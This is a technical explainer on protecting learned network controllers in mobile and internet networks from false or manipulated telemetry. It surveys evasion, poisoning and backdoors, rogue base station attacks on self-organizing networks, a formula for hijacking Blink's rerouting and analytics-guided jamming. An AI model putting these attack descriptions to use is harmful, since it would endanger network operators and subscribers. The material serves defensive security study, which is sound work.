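# Securing AI controllers in communications networks against manipulated sensor and telemetry inputs

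## How learned controllers run communications networks

A mobile network consists of base stations, which exchange radio signals with phones, and a core network, which links the base stations to one another and to the internet. Each base station serves one or more cells, the areas its antennas cover. The base stations and their software form the radio access network (RAN). Its settings, such as the tilt of an antenna, the power of a cell and which cell serves which phone, need constant adjustment as people move and equipment fails. Engineers used to make most of these changes by hand or write fixed rules for them. Operators now give a growing share of the work to learned controllers, which are programs trained on data. These controllers read measurements from the network and change its settings, alone or with a person's approval.

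Telemetry usually means those measurements, along with the counters, logs and alarms that phones and network equipment report automatically. A controller has no other information about the network. Anyone who can alter the telemetry can therefore steer the controller's decisions without breaking into it, so securing a controller starts with protecting its telemetry.

### The control loop

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, switches the heating on or off to reach a target, and measures again. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action affects the next measurement. A network controller also works in a closed loop, but it adds a step of inference. It measures signal strengths and cell loads, then uses them to infer something that no single measurement gives directly, such as which cell will run out of capacity next. It changes the network based on that inference and measures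 again. A wrong inference does little damage as long as the next round of measurements reveals it.

In older controllers, an engineer writes the rules for choosing actions from measurements. Many learned controllers instead develop this mapping through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score for the results. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* that this approach is attractive because the program learns how its actions affect performance over time, without being given the right answer for every situation or a complete mathematical model of the radio environment. One practical difficulty they list is that telemetry arrives late and in aggregated form. Even without an attacker, the controller therefore works from coarse, slightly outdated information.

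### O-RAN and its timescales

For years, closed loops of this kind ran inside equipment suppliers' own software, where an operator could set targets but not choose the algorithm. AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange formed the O-RAN Alliance in 2018 to change that (Chih-Lin I, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Intelligence as a Founding Principle*). Its specifications, known as O-RAN, let an operator build a radio access network (RAN) with parts from different suppliers. They split the base station into a radio unit at the antenna, a distributed unit that schedules transmissions, and a central unit that manages each phone's connection. The RAN intelligent controller (RIC), a platform above these units, hosts control applications, including ones from independent companies.

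The RIC comes in two forms, because some decisions need minutes of history and others need an answer within a fraction of a second. Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, set out the division of labour, together with a third type of application that researchers have proposed for still faster work:

| Application | Where it runs | Time for one loop | What it reads | What it does |
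|---|---|---|---|---|
| rApp | The slower RIC | More than 1 second | Historical and management data from the whole network | Sets policies and supports model training |
| xApp | The near-real-time RIC | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Recent measurements from base stations, and policies from rApps | Requests changes to cells or individual phones |
| dApp (proposed) | Inside the distributed or central unit | Under 10 milliseconds | Raw radio data | Controls functions within the unit |

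Three interfaces, E2, A1 and O1, carry most of the traffic. Base stations send measurements over E2 to the near-real-time RIC, which sends commands back the same way. The slower RIC sends policies to the near-real-time RIC over A1. O1 carries management data such as fault alarms and long-term counters. An xApp mostly reads key performance measurements (KPMs), which summarise a period of time for a phone, a cell or a whole unit. Examples include a phone's throughput and the share of a cell's radio capacity in use.

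### One decision, from phone to command

A hypothetical operator runs six neighbouring cells. Once a second, its learned controller, an xApp, reads the phones' signal reports and each cell's load, then moves phones from crowded cells to quieter ones. An rApp sets the target, such as keeping every cell at or below 80 per cent of capacity. One second is at the slow end of the range for an xApp, but still far too fast for a person to approve each move.

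Suppose that someone carries a phone from cell 2 towards cell 3. The phone regularly measures the strength of the signals from both, and the network has told it when to report. The commonest reporting rule, event A3, compares the neighbour's signal *M*<sub>N</sub> with the serving cell's signal *M*<sub>S</sub>:

*M*<sub>N</sub> > *M*<sub>S</sub> + offset + hysteresis

Both added terms are safety margins that stop phones from switching back and forth between cells. In *Enabling AI-Native Mobility in 6G*, Narayana, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded an offset of 3 decibels, a hysteresis of 2 decibels and a waiting time of 256 milliseconds in a commercial 5G network in Chennai. With those settings, cell 3's signal must stay about three times as strong as cell 2's for a quarter of a second before the phone starts reporting. The phone then reports every 240 milliseconds.

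The network decides whether a phone's report leads to a handover, the transfer of the phone to another cell. In the six-cell example, the learned controller makes that decision. *Handover Configurations in Operational 5G Networks* (Ghoshal, Khan and colleagues, 2025) analyses 48,426 handovers on the Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T networks, logged over more than 15,000 kilometres of driving across the United States. Event A3 triggered 60 to 70 per cent of these handovers. Of all the events that phones reported, only 13 per cent led to a handover at AT&T, 18 per cent at T-Mobile and 31 per cent at Verizon.

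The base station forwards its measurements over E2. *Toward Native ISAC Support in O-RAN Architectures for 6G* (2026) reports a median delay of 3.9 milliseconds for telemetry and 0.7 milliseconds for the returning control message, though in a test of radio sensing rather than handover. Transport can therefore take very little of the second. The xApp combines the phone's report with the loads of the six cells, and if cell 3 has room, it asks the central unit to move the phone there. *xDevSM* (2026) demonstrates this path on working equipment. An xApp read a phone's KPMs and sent a handover request, and the central unit moved the phone from one distributed unit to another during a download. The experimenters ran the loop three times.

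Issuing the command and waiting for confirmation takes longer than carrying the data. In tests with emulated base stations, a prototype in *Towards Energy- and QoS-aware Load Balancing for 5G Advanced* (2025) needed 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per phone. It handled phones one at a time because the command format did not support batching, and a controller under the same limit could move five to eight phones a second. Finally, the phone briefly loses its connection while it tunes to the new cell, typically for 40 to 60 milliseconds and at worst for 100 or more, according to *Look Before Switch* (2025).

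These figures add up to roughly half a second from the moment cell 3 becomes clearly stronger, plus up to a second's wait for the controller's next turn. The total is only a rough guide because the figures come from different networks and test rigs. For comparison, Ghoshal and colleagues cite an earlier study of 4G networks in which most handovers came 80 to 230 milliseconds after the phone's last report. After the move, the cells report new loads and the loop starts again.

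### Evasion, poisoning, backdoors and eavesdropping

Evasion means altering a trained model's inputs, without changing the model itself, so that it gives a wrong output. In the six-cell network, an attacker might make cell 4 appear half empty when it is nearly full. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) tests such attacks on xApps and rApps, whose models handle tasks such as energy saving, interference detection and radio capacity scheduling. Some papers on O-RAN call false live measurements "poisoning", which confuses evasion with a separate problem that has different remedies.

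Strictly, poisoning means altering the data from which a model learns. Mayhoub and colleagues note that training usually takes place in the management layer, because that layer collects data from the whole network. If someone falsifies several weeks of records for cell 4, a model trained on them may wrongly learn that the cell copes well with evening crowds. The error remains until somebody retrains the model on sound data, even if the attacker has left and every live measurement is accurate.

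A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen pattern occurs in its inputs. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data or by tampering with the model file before delivery. The six-cell controller might balance loads well for months and then, on one unusual combination of cell loads, send every phone to cell 1. Ordinary acceptance tests will probably miss this, since a tester has no reason to try that combination.

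Engineers can easily underrate eavesdropping because it changes nothing in the network. Signalling data can reveal who a subscriber is and where, which is itself harmful, and an eavesdropper may also collect material for a later attack. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) describes an attacker who has access only to a model and its outputs. The attacker uses them to build an approximate copy, called a substitute model, designs an attack on the copy, and then transfers the attack to the original. Telemetry leaked from the six-cell network, together with a record of which phones moved, would give an attacker training examples for a substitute model.

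### Why a sound controller does harm on false inputs

A learned controller chooses its actions from telemetry, which may not match the network's true condition. Testing can show that the controller acts appropriately when the telemetry is accurate. If an attacker makes the telemetry describe a different condition, the controller will take the action suited to that condition even though it has not malfunctioned, and a more accurate controller will do so more reliably.

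A closed loop normally corrects mistakes by measuring again, but it can make them worse when the measurements are false. Suppose that cell 4 runs at 90 per cent of capacity while its telemetry shows 30. The controller sends phones there, and their connections slow down. A second later it checks the result, but the false telemetry still shows a quiet cell, so it sends more. At the prototype's rate of five to eight phones a second, about 300 to 490 phones could arrive within a minute unless cell 4 has its own limit on admissions.

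Encryption and digital signatures can establish which device sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but a phone can still sign a false report. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) points out that authenticating a channel does not make its content true, and that control loops act on the content.

An attacker can manipulate a controller without falsifying any data, just as a candle under a thermostat can leave the rest of the house cold even though the sensor reports the temperature correctly. Phones can create a real load or a real radio condition and report it truthfully, and every cryptographic check will pass. Al-Eryani calls this the strongest form of the attack. That seems right about cryptography but less so about defence in general, because the telemetry still matches the network. A monitor can therefore use it to detect when the network approaches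 an unsafe condition and hand control to a simpler program. Al-Eryani also treats this attacker as one that such an arrangement can contain.

An attacker who falsifies measurements can make a dangerous condition produce the same telemetry as a safe one. No program that reads only the telemetry can then respond to the two conditions differently, however much computing power or training data it has. Whether an attacker can do this depends on which measurements they cannot alter.

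### What operators run in late 2026

The most visible example is T-Mobile in the United States. When a cell site fails, its "self-organizing network" software adjusts antennas at nearby sites to cover the gap. T-Mobile's *T‑Mobile Adds New AI-Powered Intelligence and Resilience* (2026) reports more than 30,000 antenna adjustments during Winter Storm Fern in January. It also says the software, together with generators, helped restore coverage within one hour to 68 per cent of the customers who had lost it, and within eight hours to 98 per cent. A month later the company's chief technology officer, John Saw, gave Reuters figures of 66 and 90 per cent, in a story that CNA carried. Rounding cannot explain the difference at eight hours, and neither source gives the software's contribution separately.

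In September T-Mobile began to expand an addition called AutoPilot across the country. AutoPilot works out which adjustments would achieve a desired outcome, and in T-Mobile's tests it made them in about half the time. Another T-Mobile system prepares capacity before large events. During that summer's football World Cup, T-Mobile's AI reportedly made more than 11,000 automatic adjustments in 12 cities (Tomás, *T-Mobile uses AI to reshape network investment and resilience*, 2026). Verizon says its automated closed loops have carried out more than 70 million network configurations (Constellation Research, *Verizon aims for autonomous network*, 2026).

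AT&T has automated the analysis of trouble tickets, the records that staff open when something breaks, and in some cases the repair as well. Its chief technology officer, Jeremy Legg, told Reuters in October that handing entire networks to autonomous systems is still "years away" because complex problems need people. The company's chief data officer had earlier given an example of how the work might be divided (Markus, 2025, *Bringing Agentic Power to Bear Across AT&T’s Entire Business*). In this example, one AI agent correlates telemetry to locate a fault and opens a ticket, a second proposes a fix and writes the code for it, and an engineer oversees both.

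Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian Agent, which is live in Germany, consists of several agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 language model. One searches public directories and social media for upcoming events and estimates their size. Another checks whether nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic, and a third reallocates resources or changes configurations. The company says this work now takes a few minutes instead of about an hour. The search step matters for security because strangers write the pages that the agent reads. Deutsche Telekom says the agent automatically verifies what it gathers, but doesn't explain how. Attacks on language-model agents of this type also work differently from feeding a controller a false load figure.

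None of these operators describes its system as an xApp on a RIC. I and colleagues write that RICs are already in use "in operator labs and research testbeds". So the fast learned loop in the six-cell example, which much of the attack research targets, is quite different from what the large operators say they run. Their live systems mostly repair faults and prepare for crowds, but they still act on telemetry, and T-Mobile's now do so nationwide.

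### The record of incidents

A limited search, mostly of research papers, found no confirmed case of anyone using false telemetry to manipulate a learned controller in a live network. The search did not cover news archives, so it may have missed cases. All the demonstrations it found took place in laboratories, simulators or testbeds.

*A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) surveys experiments in which malicious xApps falsified the radio images and KPMs that other applications on the RIC depend on. In another experiment it covers, an attack through the RIC diverted users' traffic so that it never reached its destination. Aizikovich (2025), in *Rogue Cell*, tested how a base station that sends false data affects an xApp that steers traffic. The 2026 survey found only one comprehensive study of the distributed unit, the central unit and the link between them,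 although many KPMs originate there.

The lack of recorded attacks offers operators some reassurance, because laboratory attacks often assume a foothold that may be hard to gain in a commercial network, such as a malicious application already installed on the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC). But few RICs appear to be in commercial service, so attackers have had few targets. A successful attack might also go unrecognised. Phones crowding into one cell would look like ordinary congestion or a badly tuned model, and if the attacker had used real phones to create real load, the logs would contain no forged message for an investigator to find.

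## Finding every input and who can change it

Before an operator can protect a controller's telemetry, it has to list where each number comes from and who could change it. This is mostly clerical work, but it can reveal people nobody had thought of as having access to the controller, such as the staff of a company that sells the operator a calendar of local events.

The list records three kinds of access. A person can *write* an input if they can set it to a value they choose. They can *influence it honestly* if they can change what the sensor measures, so that a working sensor reports a different number. Subscribers do this unintentionally with every download, which adds to a cell's load. Other people can only *read* the input, which doesn't directly harm the controller but may help someone prepare an attack.

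### Tracing one number to its origin

In the six-cell example, the xApp reads the load of cell 4 from a database that the applications on the RIC share. Platform software writes the load there after unpacking a message that arrives over E2. The cell's distributed unit sends that message after averaging the share of radio capacity that its scheduler hands out over the reporting period. The scheduler hands out capacity because phones have data to send or receive. The trace can stop at the people using the phones, since nothing further back is a measurement.

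At each step, the operator asks who could alter the value, what real event would change it, and who can see it. Those who could alter this number include the supplier of the distributed unit's software, the administrators of its server, the developer of the RIC platform, and any other application with permission to write to the database. If the E2 link is unprotected, anyone who controls a switch along it could also alter the number.

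A trace that ends at the E2 interface is incomplete, because it shows how a number arrived but not where it came from. In their survey, Mayhoub and colleagues classify the sources of data separately from the paths by which applications get it. E2 can carry both a load figure that the base station counted and a signal strength that a phone supplied, and different people can change each one.

Some inputs are easy to miss because they don't look like telemetry, such as the 80 per cent load target and the confirmation that a handover succeeded or failed. If another xApp supplies a forecast of next minute's load, that forecast is an input too. Anyone who can write the data behind the forecast can change it, and so can whoever developed the forecasting xApp.

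It also helps to record how far each writer can move the number. Suppose the controller reads the average signal strength of the *n* phones in cell 2. If one phone's report is wrong by *d* decibels, the average moves by *d*/*n*. With 100 phones, a 20-decibel error shifts it by only 0.2 decibels. But the handover rule uses each phone's own report, so the same error has its full effect on the decision about that phone. If software raises an alarm whenever a single phone reports something odd, any one phone can trigger it.

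### The inputs of the six-cell controller

*Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) identifies who could tamper with machine learning in O-RAN, including phones, application developers, platform software developers, suppliers of the underlying cloud software and hardware, and outside companies that provide data or models. The table below applies the same approach to the six cells. It assumes that the operator encrypts and authenticates E2 traffic and gives each xApp its own database permissions. Without those two measures, the column of writers would be longer.

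| Input | Where it originates | Who can write it | Who can influence it honestly | Who can only read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phone's signal report | The phone's modem | Whoever controls the modem; whoever controls the base station that receives the report | Anyone who moves the phone or transmits on the same frequency | Monitoring xApps without write permission |
| A cell's load counter | The distributed unit | The unit's software supplier; administrators of its server | Every subscriber in the cell | Network planners; monitoring xApps |
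| Messages in transit over E2 | The base station | Holders of the keys at either end | Anyone on the path who can delay or drop messages | People on the path, who see only the size and timing of messages |
| The RIC's shared database | Platform software and xApps | Every xApp with write permission; the platform's developer; suppliers of the cloud software and hardware | Everyone who can influence the measurements stored there | xApps with read permission only |
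| The load target | The rApp on the slower RIC | The rApp's developer; the operator's staff; the developer of the slower RIC | Subscribers, through the past traffic that the rApp analyses | Other xApps that receive the policy |
| Outside data, such as an events calendar | A company outside the network | The company; anyone who supplies entries to it | Organisers who move or cancel an event | The company's other customers |

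Delaying a message doesn't fit neatly into the columns. The delay leaves the message's contents and signature intact, but the network may have changed by the time the message arrives. In a one-second control loop, a delay of a few seconds is enough to make the message out of date.

More parties can write to the shared database than to any other input. According to Habler and colleagues, the platform gives O-RAN applications ready-made functions for reading telemetry and for reading and writing the shared storage. An application installed for an unrelated purpose can therefore become a source of telemetry if its permissions are too broad. Even an honest developer's application can be compromised. Habler and colleagues point to supply-chain attacks such as SolarWinds, in which intruders reached a company's customers through its software. Detecting malicious applications and models requires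 separate checks before installation.

The database also means that two inputs that look independent may not be. A controller might check the phones' signal reports against recent handover statistics and find that they agree. If both are stored in the same database and one xApp can write to both, their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate.

An infected app on an ordinary phone probably can't forge a signal report. The modem produces the reports, and 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, describes it as generally secure against malicious software elsewhere on the phone (*Study on 5G security enhancements against False Base Stations (FBS)*, 2023). However, an attacker could build a phone out of a programmable radio and send whatever reports they like.

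Several of the table's other entries are based on O-RAN's design, and few experiments support them. According to *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN*, researchers have neglected the management layer, the cloud platform and the distributed unit, although the specifications list dozens of threats to them.

### Three attackers

Planning a separate defence against every name in the table would take too long, but most of them fall into three groups according to what the attacker can do to the telemetry.

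The first attacker changes real network conditions and reports them accurately, using ordinary phones with ordinary subscriptions. Suppose that 40 of these phones start large downloads in cell 4 and raise its load from 60 to 90 per cent. The controller moves other customers to neighbouring cells, as designed, and may move them back when the downloads stop. Repeating this can keep customers moving between cells, and each move briefly interrupts a connection. The attacker has to be in the cell or have phones there, and can add only as much load as those phones can use. Even a small increase may be enough, though, if the cell is already near its limit.

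The second attacker falsifies some measurements and leaves the rest alone, for example by building a phone that sends invented signal reports or by tampering with an unprotected link. The untouched measurements may then contradict the false ones. For instance, ten fake phones can report poor reception from cell 2, but they can't alter the reports of the 90 genuine phones beside them.

The third attacker controls a base station or the RIC platform. This attacker can carry out false data injection, rewriting every number that passes through and making the false values agree with one another. Aizikovich's *Rogue Cell* describes an attack from such a base station. The operator will see contradictions only if it has a protected measurement, one that arrives by a route the attacker doesn't control.

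A transmitter that impersonates a cell without any connection to the operator's network falls between the first attacker and the second. Nearby phones accurately report a strong signal bearing cell 3's identity, but cell 3 didn't send it, so the controller gets a false picture of cell 3's coverage. 3GPP similarly distinguishes an attacker who builds a phone to send false reports from one who creates a false radio environment around phones that report accurately. Most papers call this transmitter a rogue, fake or false base station, so it is easy to confuse with the base station in *Rogue Cell*, which had legitimate access to the network.

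### What encryption and authentication leave open

Encryption and authentication protect a message in transit, but they don't check whether its contents match the state of the network. Even that check would not catch the first attacker, because the 40 phones have valid subscriptions and cell 4 really is at 90 per cent. Any defence against this attacker has to govern how the controller responds to accurate data, for example by limiting how quickly it can move customers back and forth.

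Authentication does more against the second attacker. On the E2 link, it removes everyone between the two ends from the list of writers. It also ties each phone's reports to a subscription, which the operator can suspend. But the phone stays on the list, and so does anyone who can deceive it. *Bridging the Security Gap* (2025) describes a 5G attack in which a transmitter imitates a neighbouring cell and the phone includes that cell in its measurement report. The serving base station accepts the report because it came over the secure link, and starts a handover to the imitated cell if the reported signal is strong enough.

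Authentication offers no protection from the third attacker, who already holds the keys.

### The rogue base station experiments of 2018

The clearest demonstration of this gap involved self-organizing network software, which follows rules rather than a learned model. Introduced with 4G, this software lets base stations configure themselves, tune their settings and repair faults, and it relies heavily on reports from phones. In *LTE Network Automation under Threat*, Shaik and Borgaonkar (2018) used about 300 dollars' worth of equipment to examine what would happen if someone placed a rogue base station among the phones.

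The rogue transmitter broadcast the identity of a real cell and didn't need to exchange any messages with phones. 4G phones measure the cells they detect and report them over the encrypted connection they set up after authentication, so they passed the false information to the network even though every security feature was working. Shaik and Borgaonkar's slides label the information that the self-organizing software receives from phones and base stations "Trusted and Unverified".

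What followed depended on which rule the false information triggered.

One rule made base stations discover their neighbours automatically. When a phone reported an unfamiliar cell, the base station added the cell to a table and tried to connect to it over X2, the link between 4G base stations. The procedure did not require authorisation for new connections. The rogue transmitter imitated several cells at once, which made genuine base stations flood each other with setup messages.

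A second rule dealt with identity conflicts between cells. Each 4G cell broadcasts a short number, its physical cell identity, and adjacent cells on the same frequency must use different ones. If a base station learned that a neighbour was using its number, it restarted to choose another. The rogue transmitter only had to copy the number for phones to report a conflict, even though no real neighbour was using it. The restart took up to seven or eight minutes, depending on the device's configuration. During that time the cell was out of service, and its phones moved to other 4G cells or fell back to 2G and 3G.

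The third attack used the handover procedure. During a call, a phone reported a strong signal from what appeared to be a neighbouring cell, and the network ordered a handover. The signal came from a rogue transmitter that had no keys for the call, so the handover failed and the call dropped. The phone then filed a failure report, as the standard requires, containing the identity of the genuine cell. After enough of these reports, the self-organizing software treated that cell as faulty and began to repair it, in some cases disconnecting the base station from the live network. Shaik and Borgaonkar write that an attacker could discredit a genuine base station within two minutes. The damage could outlast the attack, because the software has to collect new statistics for a period before it changes its settings back.

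The test setting limits how much these results establish. The paper says the researchers confirmed the attacks against commercial operators, but they transmitted only inside a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, and only against their own test phones. They used base stations with self-organizing software and didn't name the models. On a live network they only listened, with the operator's permission, so the restart time was measured on test equipment. The paper's claim that an attacker could shut down service across 2 square kilometres of a city looks like a projection, since the slides give the transmitter's range as 50 metres without an amplifier. The evidence that the problem was widespread is also uneven, because the researchers tested phones with modems from four makers but relied on documentation from four suppliers for network equipment.

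According to the slides, experts at two large European operators nevertheless confirmed the weaknesses. They and the operators' association GSMA mostly suggested automating less, for instance by changing cell identities only during maintenance periods. Another suggestion was to unplug a defective base station, but the base station in this attack works properly, so unplugging it would achieve what the attacker wanted.

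A learned controller that reads the same reports has the same problem, and training might hide it. With an explicit rule such as "restart on an identity clash", an engineer can see how little evidence triggers a restart.

### What persists in 5G

5G encrypts the subscriber's permanent identity, which earlier rogue base stations were built to collect, but the weakness that the 2018 experiments exploited remains. Phones measure neighbouring cells from a synchronization signal and a short broadcast message. 3GPP confirms that neither has any security protection in 5G, so a phone can't tell whether the cell it is measuring is genuine. *Securing 5G Bootstrapping* (2025) traces the wider problem to the fact that base stations aren't authenticated while a phone is first connecting.

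5G also does not verify what the reports contain. *Don't hand it Over*, a 2021 study by Evangelos Bitsikas and Christina Pöpper, mainly tested 5G handovers and found the weaknesses "unmitigated to date". The researchers said the problem "affects all generations since 2G" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2021). An attacker can also bypass 5G by using a powerful fake 4G cell to draw phones away from a genuine 5G one, because phones preferentially connect to cells with strong signals (*Integrity Under Siege*, 2025).

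It is harder to say whether the outages of 2018 would happen again. 3GPP expects the effects of such an attack to be local, and thinks causing them on a large scale would be expensive or impossible. It also says that proper self-organizing software allows for false reports and may suffer little or no effect, while poor software could still produce signalling floods and cell outages. The study gives no measurements to support this, though 3GPP may well be right about scale, given the short range of the equipment. An operator can only find out which kind of software they have bought by testing it.

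Reports from many phones can be compared to filter out false ones from a single rogue phone, according to *Examples of using measurement reports*, an annex to 3GPP's 5G security standard. A rogue base station is harder to filter out this way because it deceives every phone within range, so their reports will agree.

Digital signatures on the broadcasts would let phones reject forged ones, and 3GPP's study examines several such schemes. But an attacker could still retransmit a genuine signed broadcast somewhere else. A phone that receives both copies may notice the duplicate identity, but a phone beyond the real cell's range receives only the attacker's copy. A timestamp helps only if the permitted delay is too short for the relay to succeed. Phones can't reject every relayed signal, because operators use repeaters to extend coverage. The study describes relaying as difficult in practice,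 with a security impact that "remains to be seen".

In the September 2023 version, 3GPP reached no conclusion on signed broadcasts, on detecting false base stations or on protecting self-organizing networks from false reports. The subject has since moved to 3GPP's 6G security study, where an October 2025 draft again raises the risk from unprotected signals. Samsung, SK Telecom and InterDigital's *System Information protection and base station authenticity/paging protection* (February 2026) proposed, for study, that 6G give phones a way to verify broadcasts. That change would not extend the protection to phones and base stations already in service.

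### Blue boxes and data-driven internet traffic

Telephone networks had the same weakness before mobile networks existed. In the 1960s, people made free long-distance calls with "blue boxes", devices that played the tones telephone exchanges used to control calls. This worked because control signals travelled on the same channel as the callers' voices. Phone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel.

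Meier, Holterbach and colleagues (2019), in *(Self) Driving Under the Influence*, argue that data-driven networks bring back the old problem of manipulated inputs. Conventional internet routers choose paths from messages they exchange with other routers, so an attacker first needs access to that exchange. Data-driven networks choose paths by monitoring traffic, which anyone with an internet connection can send.

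Their main case is Blink, which Holterbach and others designed to route around failures quickly. When a path fails, senders get no acknowledgements and resend their packets. Blink watches a sample of connections, typically 64, for each block of destination addresses. If half of them resend packets, it infers a failure and switches to another path. It removes connections from the sample when they end or send nothing for two seconds, and it replaces the whole sample every 8.5 minutes.

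An attacker can fill the sample with connections that never fall silent. Honest connections keep leaving, and each vacancy is another chance for a malicious one to get in and stay. If malicious connections make up a share *q* of the total and an honest one stays for *T* seconds on average, the probability that a malicious connection holds a given place after *t* seconds is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>

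Meier and colleagues took *T* as 8.37 seconds, from recorded internet traffic, and *q* as 5.25 per cent. By the end of the 8.5 minutes, the formula gives *p* = 0.96, or about 62 of the 64 places, and the attacker needs only 32. Meier and colleagues report an average time of 172 seconds to reach 32, and their simulations, with 2,000 honest connections and 105 malicious ones, took about 200 seconds. The formula gives about 108 seconds for these values, so it may leave something out, but all three times are well within the 8.5 minutes. With 32 places, the attacker can repeat packets and make Blink reroute everyone's traffic, possibly onto a path that the attacker controls. Five per cent of the traffic to a popular destination is a lot, but Meier and colleagues consider it within reach of a small network of hijacked computers.

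Blink's count stays accurate throughout the attack because the packets really do repeat, but Blink wrongly infers that a path has failed. This attacker is similar to the one who fills cell 4 with genuine downloads.

Pytheas, a system for improving video streaming, can be manipulated by two kinds of attacker. It groups similar viewers, collects their reports of picture quality and makes one decision for each group. A few viewers who falsely report poor quality can lower it for their whole group. Someone who controls a network link can get a similar result by dropping some viewers' packets, so that those viewers truthfully report poor quality. The same attacker could also slow traffic from one video server until whole groups switch to another and overload it. An attacker might push phones from one cell into its neighbour in a similar way.

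The third system, PCC, controls how fast a computer sends data. It tries slightly higher and slightly lower rates and moves towards whichever works better. An attacker on the link can drop just enough packets to make both look equally good. PCC then widens its trials, up to 5 per cent either side, and never settles on the right rate. If the attacker does this to many connections at once, the traffic at their common destination swings up and down. Encryption doesn't prevent this, since the attacker drops packets without reading them. Meier and colleagues worked out the attacks on Pytheas and PCC from the systems' designs and reported simulations only for Blink, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

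Remedies at the input have limits. Authenticating the signals would mean changing widely used protocols, and the programmable switches of 2019 couldn't perform the cryptography. Active probes could verify a signal, but they take time, and controllers watch traffic so that they can react quickly. Combining several independent signals is more promising, provided that someone can show that no attacker can manipulate them all. Phone companies could move their control tones away from the voices because the tones were never part of the conversation. That solution is of limited use here because a controller that balances load has to respond to the traffic its customers produce.

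## Protecting telemetry from eavesdroppers

Eavesdropping doesn't disrupt the network, so nobody has a reason to investigate. The harm comes later, for instance when an attacker uses the telemetry to time an attack for when the network is weakest, or it falls on a subscriber whose habits the data reveals.

### What a reader can learn

Load figures show where and when a network has the least spare capacity. Suppose cell 4 nears 80 per cent load every weekday at six, when cells 3 and 5 are also too busy to take many of its phones. Anyone who knows this can pick the hour when a few dozen ordinary phones, all downloading at once, will do the most damage.

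Telemetry can also reveal private information about a network's users. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026) lists a user's location, installed applications and shopping preferences among the things an attacker may be able to extract. Some of this can come from data that looks impersonal. A base station divides its radio capacity into small blocks, and a video call needs them in a different pattern from a shopping app. *Characterizing Encrypted Application Traffic through Cellular Radio Interface Protocol* (2024) treats that pattern as a way to infer what someone is doing on a phone without decrypting anything, using 1,217 recordings of 5G traffic collected over six months. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* cites a more direct leak, in which a misconfiguration in Virgin Media O2's 4G network in Britain exposed the locations and types of customers' devices.

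An application that can read telemetry can also collect training examples for a substitute model. Hiding the controller's commands won't prevent this in the six-cell network, because the application can work out which phones the controller moved if it can list the phones in each cell before and after a decision.

### Network analytics as a guide for interference

O-RAN's Y1 interface shares data with consumers outside the RIC. I et al. describe it as read-only access to network analytics for authorised consumers. These consumers may be the operator's own systems or other companies, such as one that coordinates connected vehicles.

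Ganiyu, Ron and colleagues (2025), in *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder*, tested what a dishonest consumer could do with this access. The consumer had valid credentials and received only the data it had subscribed to, but it passed that data to a radio transmitter that interfered with the cell. The over-the-air testbed had one base station, one phone, a RIC and the transmitter. Open-source RICs didn't yet support Y1, so the team added that support themselves. Their implementation sent nine cell-wide measurements, such as throughput and error rate, once a second.

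In the first experiment, the phone downloaded at a steady rate for about three quarters of a 270-second session and paused at random for the rest. The guided transmitter switched on only when the analytics showed traffic.

| Interference | Share of time transmitting | Fall in the phone's throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 100% | 45.4% |
| Guided by Y1 analytics | 73% | 40.5% |
| Random | 56% | 23.4% |

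Guided interference did about a fifth more damage per second of transmission than continuous interference, and it gave anyone searching for the transmitter less signal to detect.

A second experiment varied the download speed and limited how long the transmitter could be on. When the limit was 25 per cent of the session, interference aimed at the fastest downloads cut throughput by 18.1 per cent, compared with 11.9 per cent for random interference. When the limit was 10 per cent, the cuts were 11.5 and 11.1 per cent, so the analytics made almost no difference. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 per cent reduced the effect of random interference from 11.1 to 8.4 per cent, although more interference ought to do more harm, so chance may have shifted these figures by a few points.

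The testbed cell had only one phone, so its total traffic was that phone's traffic, and the analytics showed every pause. A city cell with 100 active phones is rarely silent, so an attacker there would probably save much less. A remote site with few users, or the military networks that Ganiyu and colleagues also have in mind, would be more like the testbed.

Ganiyu and colleagues tested no countermeasures and leave better access control to future work. They note that Y1 requires both sides to prove their identity with certificates, but its specification provides no way to audit consumers in detail or analyse their behaviour afterwards. The specification also omits some of the measurements they used, though they argue that ones it does list, such as packet loss and delay, would serve the same purpose.

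Removing personal data from the analytics wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the attack used none. Delaying the reports looks more promising. If they had arrived a minute late and the pauses were much shorter than that, the guided transmitter would probably have done little better than the random one.

### Detecting a tap on an optical fibre

An eavesdropper can also tap the cables. Optical fibre carries much of a network's telemetry along with its customers' traffic, so one tap may collect both.

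Light stays inside a fibre because it reflects off the boundary of the glass core. A tight bend lets some of it escape, and a detector at the bend can pick up the signal. The bend also slightly reduces the power that reaches the receiving end and changes the light's polarization, the direction in which its electric field oscillates. Malik, Dipto and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Anomaly Detection in Fiber-Optic Networks*, recorded both effects when they closed a clamp on a fibre linked to a 13-kilometre metropolitan cable, a test they repeated about 50 times. The 98 per cent accuracy they report is for a different task, recognising when someone was shaking and hitting the fibre.

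Monitoring optical power alone is a poor way to detect a fibre tap, because the power varies even when there is no tap. *Telecommunications fiber-optic and free-space quantum local area networks* (2025) reports that power in buried fibre at a US Air Force site varied by up to 5 per cent over 5 kilometres and up to 15 per cent over 30 kilometres. A tap that diverts a few per cent of the light could therefore go unnoticed.

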